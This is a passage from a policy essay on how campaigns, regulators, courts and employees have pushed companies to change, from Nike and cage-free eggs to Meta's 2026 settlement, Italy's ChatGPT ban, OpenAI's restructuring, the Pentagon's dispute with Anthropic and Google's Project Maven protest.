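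Nike depended on its image, which students and shoppers were attacking. The company's profit roughly halved in the 1998 financial year, although Asia's financial crisis and changing fashions were probably larger causes than the campaign. In May 1998, about seven years after the first reports of such conditions, its founder, Phil Knight, admitted that people associated Nike's products with "slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". He promised a higher minimum age for workers, cleaner factory air and outside monitoring. In 2005 Nike published the names of its factories, which it had long refused to do.

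The later evidence on working conditions is mixed. Nike gave Richard Locke, then a professor at MIT, and his colleagues its audit records from more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. They found that conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers had stayed the same or become worse. In a separate comparison, two Mexican factories with similar audit scores treated their workers very differently, so an audit could miss what mattered most to workers.

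The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse compared Indonesian factories that campaigners had targeted to other factories in the country. They found large real wage increases and no significant loss of jobs at the targeted factories, though some smaller ones became more likely to close. Together, these findings suggest that the campaign changed the factories it targeted much more than routine inspection changed the rest.

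Shoppers who disliked Nike could switch brands the same day, and Nike could tell a supplier to improve or lose its orders. An AI developer makes its most contested decisions inside the company, where nobody has the kind of power over it that Nike had over a shoe factory.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals wanted food companies to stop buying eggs from hens kept in small cages. They usually asked first. If a company refused, they organised protests and embarrassing publicity until it agreed to stop by a set date. Between 2015 and 2018, most of the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and caterers made such pledges.

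Campaigners won about 3,000 new corporate policies on eggs and other farm animal welfare issues in roughly a decade. By 2023 almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, which was 88% of those that had promised to do so by the end of 2022. The count comes from a major funder of the campaigns and gives a small hotel group the same weight as a supermarket chain. The share of American laying hens living outside cages, which provides a check on that count, rose from less than 10% in 2015 to about 40% by 2024.

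McDonald's met its American target for cage-free eggs in early 2024, almost two years ahead of schedule. Kroger and Walmart, which sell far more eggs, backed away from pledges to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. Some states have also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so the increase in cage-free eggs can't be credited to the campaigns alone.

The cage-free egg campaigns did not threaten any company's survival. They worked because the extra cost was small and predictable, which fits the cost model, and because anyone could ask whether the eggs came from caged hens. The pledges also came from businesses that bought eggs, and farmers followed their customers. Companies that use AI models might agree to similar buying rules. But food companies had up to ten years to comply, and eggs did not change in that time. An AI developer given ten years would go through many generations of models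 before the deadline.

### Facebook and Meta

Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, is the closest comparison because it is now a frontier AI developer itself, and because it faced four different kinds of pressure in seven years with Mark Zuckerberg in control throughout.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for breaking a 2012 settlement. The penalty came after a political consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica, obtained data from millions of Facebook accounts. It was a record for a privacy case and equalled about a month of Facebook's revenue. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then renamed Meta, of breaking the 2019 settlement as well, which Meta denied.

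Shareholders later sued, alleging that the directors had agreed to the FTC's terms to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg and Meta reach settlement seeking $8 billion* reports that Jeffrey Zients, a former director, denied this in court. The defendants settled before a judge could decide. If the shareholders were right, the threat of holding Zuckerberg personally liable gave the FTC more leverage than any threat to the company.

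The advertiser boycott of Facebook in July 2020 left the company's main business unchanged, though Facebook agreed to an outside audit of how it handled harmful content and created a senior civil rights post. More than 1,000 companies stopped buying advertisements in protest against hateful content. Facebook's shares fell 8% in a day when Unilever joined, but soon recovered, and its revenue for July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. The company had millions of advertisers, most of them small businesses with no obvious alternative, and the hundred largest brought in only about 16% of its revenue.

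In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left. Some of it concerned Instagram's effect on teenage girls. Within two weeks the company paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram. The larger effect came through the courts. State attorneys general opened an investigation that year, and 29 states sued in 2023. Ortutay (2026) connects the investigation with the newspaper reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

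The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. It will pay up to $17 billion over ten years (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion.

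Meta's settlement will give under-18s a default limit of two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide the number of likes from them and accept an independent auditor. These terms affect its main business, holding people's attention, but only for teenagers. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that an important part was weaker than it looked. Teenagers have to switch on the non-personalised feed themselves, and few people change their default settings.

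The payment is small for a company of Meta's size. Jackson puts it at about three months' profit, and Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, puts it at about 1% of the revenue Meta expects over the decade. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If losing would have cost $300 billion, a 6% chance of losing had an expected cost of $18 billion, more than the settlement. Settling also kept Zuckerberg off the witness stand and further internal documents out of the newspapers. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, thought these risks explained the timing.

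Meta also tried to extend the settlement's burdens to its competitors. About $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar limits and making payments of their own. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argues that teenagers who meet a limit on one app move to another. That is probably true, but Meta also has a business reason to say it, since it could lose those teenagers to TikTok. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals. TikTok has since settled with Alabama on terms that she considers pretty weak compared with Meta's, and its payment more than doubles if enough other states settle too.

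It is too early to say whether the changes will last. The auditor will review Meta's compliance for only five years of the ten-year agreement. The daily limit and the overnight block also end after five years unless YouTube and TikTok join. Florida is still in court, and New Mexico has won several judgments, including one for $25 billion in a data privacy case. Pressure that began with Instagram has already reached an AI product. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the judge in an earlier New Mexico ruling ordered restrictions on AI chatbots along with a monthly time limit for minors.

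The states could rely on existing consumer protection law, a large group of identifiable children and the company's own research. Someone who wants a developer to train its models more slowly has no comparable law, so the case is a better guide to what might happen when chatbots harm their users.

### Which reforms lasted

| Case | What the target stood to lose | Time to the main change | What kept it in place | Did it last? |
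|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Reputation, freedom from regulation | 10 months from the book to the law | Federal law covering every carmaker | Yes, despite fights over later rules |
| Nuclear operators | Permission to operate at all | 9 months to INPO | Regulator, insurer and other operators | Mostly |
| Chemical makers | Public trust, freedom from new laws | About 5 years | A code with weak sanctions | The programme did; members did not outperform |
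| Nike | Brand and sales | About 7 years | Audits and published factory names | Partly |
| Egg buyers | Bad publicity | Months for a pledge, up to 10 years to fulfil it | Public deadlines, some state laws | Mostly |
| Meta | Very large damages, exposure at trial | 5 years from the leak to the settlement | Court order and auditor | Too early to tell |

Whether a reform lasted did not depend on the size of the threat. Nuclear operators feared for their survival, but GM and the egg buyers never did. The strict threshold argument is therefore wrong as a general rule, although the threat may well have made the nuclear industry move faster.

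Enforcement explains more of the difference between these industries. A carmaker that ignored a safety standard could not legally sell the car, and a badly run nuclear plant had to answer to its insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A chemical company that neglected Responsible Care faced much weaker consequences. The egg campaigns had no legal power for most of this period, but companies knew that campaigners could target them again if they missed their deadlines.

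It also helped if a company did not lose business by complying. The 1966 law ensured this by binding every carmaker, and nuclear operators mostly did not compete with one another. Meta is spending money to try to create the same condition.

None of the six had to stop developing its main product while competitors carried on. The nuclear industry, for example, agreed to run its reactors more carefully but did not agree to run fewer of them. These cases are therefore a much better guide to demands for safety standards, audits and disclosure than to a demand for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress.

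### The case against arguing from these cases

Anyone can choose examples to suit a conclusion. Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, takes the history of the internet and social media as proof that companies ignore rules they write for themselves. Griffin was a vice-president at Mozilla, which makes a competing web browser. A writer who preferred self-regulation could cite INPO instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that research applying nuclear safety rules to AI is generally quite optimistic. Including tobacco in the table above would have made the record of forced reform look much worse. By the early 1950s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, but the cigarette companies did not reach their main settlement with the American states until 1998.

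Survivorship bias affects this evidence in two ways. Campaigns that failed early leave few records, which makes pressure look more effective than it is. Companies that a crisis destroyed are also missing from any list of reformed companies. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, collapsed in 2002 after its conviction over the Enron scandal, before the threat to its survival could lead to reform. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

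Critics also object to particular comparisons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that AI has little in common with nuclear weapons, which involve centralised control and clear physical limits, but defends the comparison with civilian nuclear power. Narrowing an analogy to one mechanism, such as how insurers and inspectors work together, is a reasonable way to preserve it, but the narrower analogy does not support a forecast that AI developers will behave as nuclear operators did.

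The difference in speed is harder to overcome. Five years passed between Haugen's disclosures and Meta's settlement, and ChatGPT is only four years old. If a campaign took as long as the one against Nike, developers might have replaced the models at issue several times before it succeeded. New rules can also apply to future models, but only if the people writing them can guess what those models will do.

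International rivalry especially weakens the most successful precedent, the 1966 US car safety law. That law worked partly because foreign carmakers had to meet the American standard before they could sell cars in the United States. A government can also bar a foreign AI company from its market, but it will struggle to stop people from downloading a model released abroad. It also can't stop that company from training a more capable model, which is what American developers say they fear.

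In all six cases, critics could also point to harm that was already happening. They had death tolls, photographs and internal research. Some of the most serious worries about AI concern disasters that have not occurred. If companies and legislators act only after a disaster, as they did after Three Mile Island and Bhopal, the reform will come too late to prevent the first one.

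## Regulators, prosecutors and courts

Government officials have four main ways to change a developer's behavior. They can block a product, withhold an approval the company needs, make the company pay for harm, or require it to publish information. A blocking order can change a product within weeks, while a lawsuit usually takes years.

### Blocking a product

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. At the end of the month Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing that data, so it shut off access there.

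The Garante stopped the product before investigating it. In April it told OpenAI that to restore the service, the company had to explain what data it used, let people correct or delete false information about themselves, and let them object to the use of their data for training. The Garante also wanted an age gate at once, a plan by 31 May for verifying users' ages, a working system by 30 September, and an information campaign on radio, on television, on the internet and in newspapers.

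ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after an absence of about four weeks. By then, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI had published a new privacy notice and created a way to get inaccurate information erased. It had also given all European users, not only Italians, a form for keeping their chats out of its training data.

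These changes required little of OpenAI, and refusing to make them would have shut it out of the Italian market. Other European authorities had begun asking similar questions, so OpenAI probably risked losing access to more than Italy.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) pointed out that it was still unsettled whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for collecting the data it had already trained on. The age gate was also weak because it relied on users to state their own age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for faults that included both problems and ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed. The Garante had got OpenAI to act quickly on everything required for reopening, but had achieved much less on the issues it let OpenAI postpone.

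Several governments acted at the same time over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also runs inside Musk's social network X. In late 2025 users found that Grok would undress people in photographs if asked. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more.

X first limited image-making to paying subscribers, which critics in Britain called "monetizing abuse". Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed with a restriction that was in force by 12 January, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation the same day. Two days later the prime minister told Parliament that X was moving to comply with British law, and X announced that Grok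 would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

The wording of X's announcement is good evidence that law caused the change. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the restriction covered all users, but only in places where such images are illegal. If X had changed its mind about the feature itself, it would have had no reason to limit the restriction to those places. The concession was also small, because people in countries without such a law gained nothing.

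The restriction also did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia had lifted their blocks by then. A regulator that restores access based on an announcement loses most of its leverage before it knows whether the fix works.

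### Withholding approval

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of officials changing how a frontier developer is organised. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI was a charity that owned a business. It was incorporated in Delaware and had its offices in California, so either state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a conversion that misused charitable assets.

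Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in 2024. That December, OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and spend the proceeds on work in fields such as health and education. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

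SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that led OpenAI's spring 2025 fundraising, could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish its restructuring by the end of the year. The attorneys general could therefore hurt OpenAI just by taking too long to decide, even if they never won a case.

In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. On 5 May OpenAI dropped the part of the plan the petitioners most objected to, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company told Bonta that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its mission.

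| | First plan, December 2024 | Final terms, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The business's own board | The nonprofit, which appoints and removes the directors |
| Safety decisions | Left to the business | Directors must put the mission ahead of investors' returns, and a nonprofit committee can stop a release |
| Separation of the two boards | No commitment | At least two nonprofit directors who do not sit on the company's board, within a year |
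| Limits on investors' profits | Removed | Removed |

OpenAI had previously capped what investors could earn, and it wanted ordinary shares so that it could raise much more money. It got them, as the bottom row of the table shows. The attorneys general won substantial concessions on who governs the company but did not restrict its ability to raise capital, which was probably what OpenAI most needed to keep. Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI also needed, used that leverage for commercial ends. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to be OpenAI's supplier.

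Dividing the credit for the change is harder. The petitioners could not block the deal, but they gave the two elected attorneys general arguments and some political cover. Musk was also suing to stop the conversion, and the $97.4 billion bid he led for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025 made it harder for OpenAI to assign them a low value. The attorneys general's part in the result is the most certain, because they were the only participants whose objection alone could have held up the deal.

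Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His description fits the record up to 2025, but the attorneys general can now ask how the nonprofit uses its power over releases, a power it would not have had under the first plan.

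### Making a company pay for harm

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Character.AI announced new protections for minors the same day, and later added a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents.

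In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims against Character.AI go ahead, which made the case much more dangerous for the company. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech, but the judge was not prepared to accept that at such an early stage. More families sued in September. In the cost model, her ruling raised p and the new suits raised L.

In October 2025 Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. This went much further than its earlier steps because it took the main product away from these users. However, minors were only about a tenth of its users by its own estimate, which limited what the company stood to lose. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in several states, without publishing the terms.

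In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it introduced them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also began building software to estimate whether a user is under 18. It denied in court that it had caused the death, but this is poor evidence that the lawsuit had no effect, because a company can change its product while contesting liability.

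The timing in both cases suggests that the lawsuits had an effect, but they were not the only pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots that lets injured users sue. Two senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own ban. The suits seem to have started the change, and the threat of legislation seems to have affected how far Character.AI went.

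Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents and can put a named family in front of a jury, which regulators often cannot do. But someone must have been harmed first, and a settlement can end the case before a court decides what the law requires.

### Requiring disclosure

Most new laws aimed at frontier developers require them to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek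 up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

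The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties by demanding documents, ordering a model off the European market, or fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

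Companies have changed their practices only modestly so far, partly because most of them already published safety frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it breaks the law if it ignores the version in force. This could matter because companies can break voluntary commitments without penalty. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before the safety report it had led people to expect. British legislators complained, but Google was not penalized.

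Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's rules for these models appears to have led to a fine against a frontier developer by early December 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The complaint would have had no legal basis a few months earlier. It also shows a weakness in holding developers to rules they write themselves, because violations are harder to prove when the rules are vague.

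Developers may also leave risks out of their reports. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires X to assess the risks of its service each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports treated Grok as a risk, although X had built Grok into the network. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". AI laws give developers much more freedom to decide what to measure than chemical plants had when they reported their emissions, so the Illinois audits may matter more than another published framework. Their value will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors are allowed to see.

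### When the state wants fewer limits

The governments discussed so far in this section mostly asked for more caution, but in 2026 the United States government used some of its strongest powers to make a developer less restrictive.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms always ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on those two uses.

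According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, using a power that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply essential goods. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was indispensable to it.

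Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth's order was far more serious because many of Anthropic's customers and suppliers also work for the military, while the $200 million agreement was worth about one day of the company's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

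Negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the label emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic briefed the government on a new model, Mythos, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. The results so far are mixed:

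- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had ignored the procedure that the first law requires. She struck down that designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, while accepting that the department may choose its own suppliers.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

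The Washington majority rejected the claim of retaliation, saying the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse military work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work done for it. In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. In November, Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed similar rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

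Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders need to know in advance what the technology will do. Lin's answer is that, in this case, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or change a model once the military had installed it, so the two limits existed only in the contract.

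The dispute counts against the threshold argument. Lin's order describes the government's measures as a threat to cripple Anthropic, and Anthropic told the courts that the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It still did not concede, and in November it completed its record share sale. Its founders saw the two limits as part of the company's purpose, so they had much more to lose by conceding than a contract was worth. They also had a good chance of winning in court. OpenAI and xAI faced a similar demand and accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. OpenAI maintained that its agreement contained its own safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo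 to his staff.

One government can also counteract another's pressure. The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly for selling blue check marks that appeared to verify users' identity. In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support X's attempt to have the fine annulled. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in three months that the department had stepped in for one of Elon Musk's companies, after a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. Campaigners who ask for stronger government powers over AI developers should therefore consider how an unfriendly administration would use those powers.

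### Slow law, small fines and friendly regulators

Many critics doubt that regulators can keep up with the industry, and the Grok cases strongly support that doubt. Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had only reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. If it finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision, let X respond and then make a final decision. The European Commission's investigation of Grok was also unfinished in December 2026, when a new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones.

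The delay is partly deliberate, because a company has a right to answer the case against it. Lin ruled against the Pentagon in part because it had denied Anthropic that right. An investigation can change a company's behavior long before it ends. When Ofcom told X that some pornography was still reaching users who had not proved their age, X changed its system immediately. Ofcom then dropped that part of the inquiry and concentrated on illegal content and complaints. Officials who can act first and investigate later, as the Garante did, avoid much of the delay, but they risk shutting down a product that turns out to be lawful.

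Another complaint is that fines are too small. A $1 million penalty equals only minutes of a large developer's revenue, as the earlier calculation showed, and X's €120 million fine means little to its owner, the world's richest man. Yet even as X fought the fine in court, it gave the Commission a plan for complying with the European rules, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Smaller companies sometimes comply after much smaller fines. In September Ofcom fined the operator of a pornography site £730,000, mostly for having no age checks, and the site introduced them. In both cases the regulator wanted a change that cost the company little.

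Others worry more about captured regulators, who serve the companies they supervise, than about weak ones. Large developers can afford lawyers, lobbyists and compliance staff, so they may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. The state laws do not support the simplest form of this charge, that such rules burden start-ups, because their main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

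It is more plausible that incumbents support a mild disclosure law because it makes a stricter one seem unnecessary. They benefit further if each company writes the framework that the state then holds it to. The best check is to ask what a law would have forced its supporters to do differently in the past year. SB 53 would have forced small changes, mainly in reporting, which is why several bills in Congress in autumn 2026 sought powers to stop a dangerous model.

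### When a threat is credible

Companies and their lawyers judge a regulator by what it can do soon, so the first thing to look for is a clear legal power that an official can use without first winning a lawsuit. The Garante had such a power, and the attorneys general could at least delay OpenAI past its investors' deadline. Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond what the law allowed, and Anthropic's lawyers could see that when they advised the company.

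Deadlines matter most when the company itself needs a matter settled by a certain date. OpenAI could lose money if it did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. X had no comparable deadline for getting an answer from Ofcom, and a long investigation suited it well enough.

The government must also be able to tolerate the consequences of carrying out its threat. Malaysia could block Grok with little harm to itself. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models enough to keep negotiating after banning them, and other agencies were soon using a newer one. A developer that sees this will reasonably expect the penalty to be eased. The problem will grow as governments come to depend on a few AI suppliers.

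A threat is credible only if the company believes that complying will end it. The Garante gave OpenAI a list of steps and let the service resume once OpenAI had taken the main ones. If officials keep adding demands, or seem mainly to want to make an example of the company, it has little to gain by conceding.

Political support can disappear partway through a case. The European Commission is trying to enforce its rules against X while the US government presses it to stop, and an attorney general may lose the next election. Signed commitments and court orders survive such changes better than an official's personal determination.

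Finally, somebody has to be able to check whether the company has obeyed. Reuters could test X's promise about Grok by typing in requests and looking at the pictures. A regulator that asks a developer to reduce the risk of a catastrophe has no test that simple, so it needs inspectors inside the company, or at least access to the models before release.

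## Employees who press from inside

Employees work with a developer's models every day, while a regulator has to ask for access. Some employees are also very hard to replace, and rival companies would gladly hire them. A developer may therefore listen to its senior researchers on matters where it would ignore its customers.

### Where their power comes from

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what an employer did, because researchers were scarce. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, opens with this remark and examines why AI workers had won several disputes with their employers. The companies depended on skilled employees and could not operate with only a few of them. Companies that sell to the public, such as Google, were also more vulnerable to bad publicity than companies with a few large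 clients.

Specialists with little experience could then earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield expected universities to train many more, which would weaken the workers' position unless demand grew as quickly. Demand for the best-known researchers grew much faster. By 2025 some pay packages had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

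Employees can believably threaten to leave because rival developers will hire them. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that such departures interrupt research and unsettle the colleagues who stay.

Employees also know what the company is doing, so they can often tell an executive's real reasons from excuses. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that safety staff "see risks before anyone else".

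In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how complaining from inside an organisation, which he called "voice", interacts with leaving it, which he called "exit". Managers take voice more seriously when they think the person complaining might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. A safety researcher who could start at a rival next month can make a strong threat to leave but has little reason to stay and argue.

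The earlier cost model gives a rough value for such a threat. Suppose 40 researchers object to a contract, each departure would cost the company $25 million in delay and recruitment, and managers expect a tenth of the group to leave. The expected loss is $100 million, which is enough to make the company give up a contract worth $30 million, but not a model release worth $2 billion. If a whole team left together, the loss could be far more than $25 million per person, because nobody who understood the work would remain.

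In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few technology workers belong to a union, and many have signed agreements that limit what they can say even after they leave.

### Project Maven, 2018

Google's contract for Project Maven, the drone video project, was worth about $9 million. Many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, a Defense Department cloud computing contract worth $10 billion. When the work became widely known in March 2018, employees wrote a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About 4,000 employees signed it, roughly 5% of the staff.

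*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes what followed. In April, executives held a discussion with some of the petition's writers for the rest of the staff to watch, but it did not calm employees. About a dozen resigned. Separately, nine influential engineers refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all the others. Google needed it to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for sensitive government contracts.

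In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technology designed mainly to injure people. In October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI.

The employees got less than they had asked for. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and promised not to build weapons instead of giving up military work. (It dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.) The protest changed what Google did, but Maven continued with other contractors.

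Nine million dollars was about 45 minutes of revenue for Google's parent company at the time. The larger cost of conceding was later military work, which was uncertain and several years away. The pressure to concede came from resignations, daily press coverage and a quarrel with people Google badly wanted to keep. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, because they all came within about three months.

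The nine engineers' refusal to build the air gap seems to have worked because of their standing at Google. The air gap was not technically difficult, and Google could probably have found other people to build it, but Boag and colleagues think the company did not want to alienate or go around engineers whom their coworkers respected.

The victory also did not settle how Google would choose its next project. In August 2018 employees learned that the company was working on a censored search engine for China, and they had to organise again. Two of them warned in an email that opposing one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

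### OpenAI, November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, it told employees little except that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he was one of the directors who had removed Altman.

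Microsoft made the threat believable. It had announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had quit in protest, and the letter said Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. An employee who threatens to resign usually risks being the only one who leaves, but that risk almost disappeared with a job waiting and nearly everyone else signing. Some employees later told reporters they had not really wanted to work for Microsoft, but the board could not test the threat without risking the whole company.

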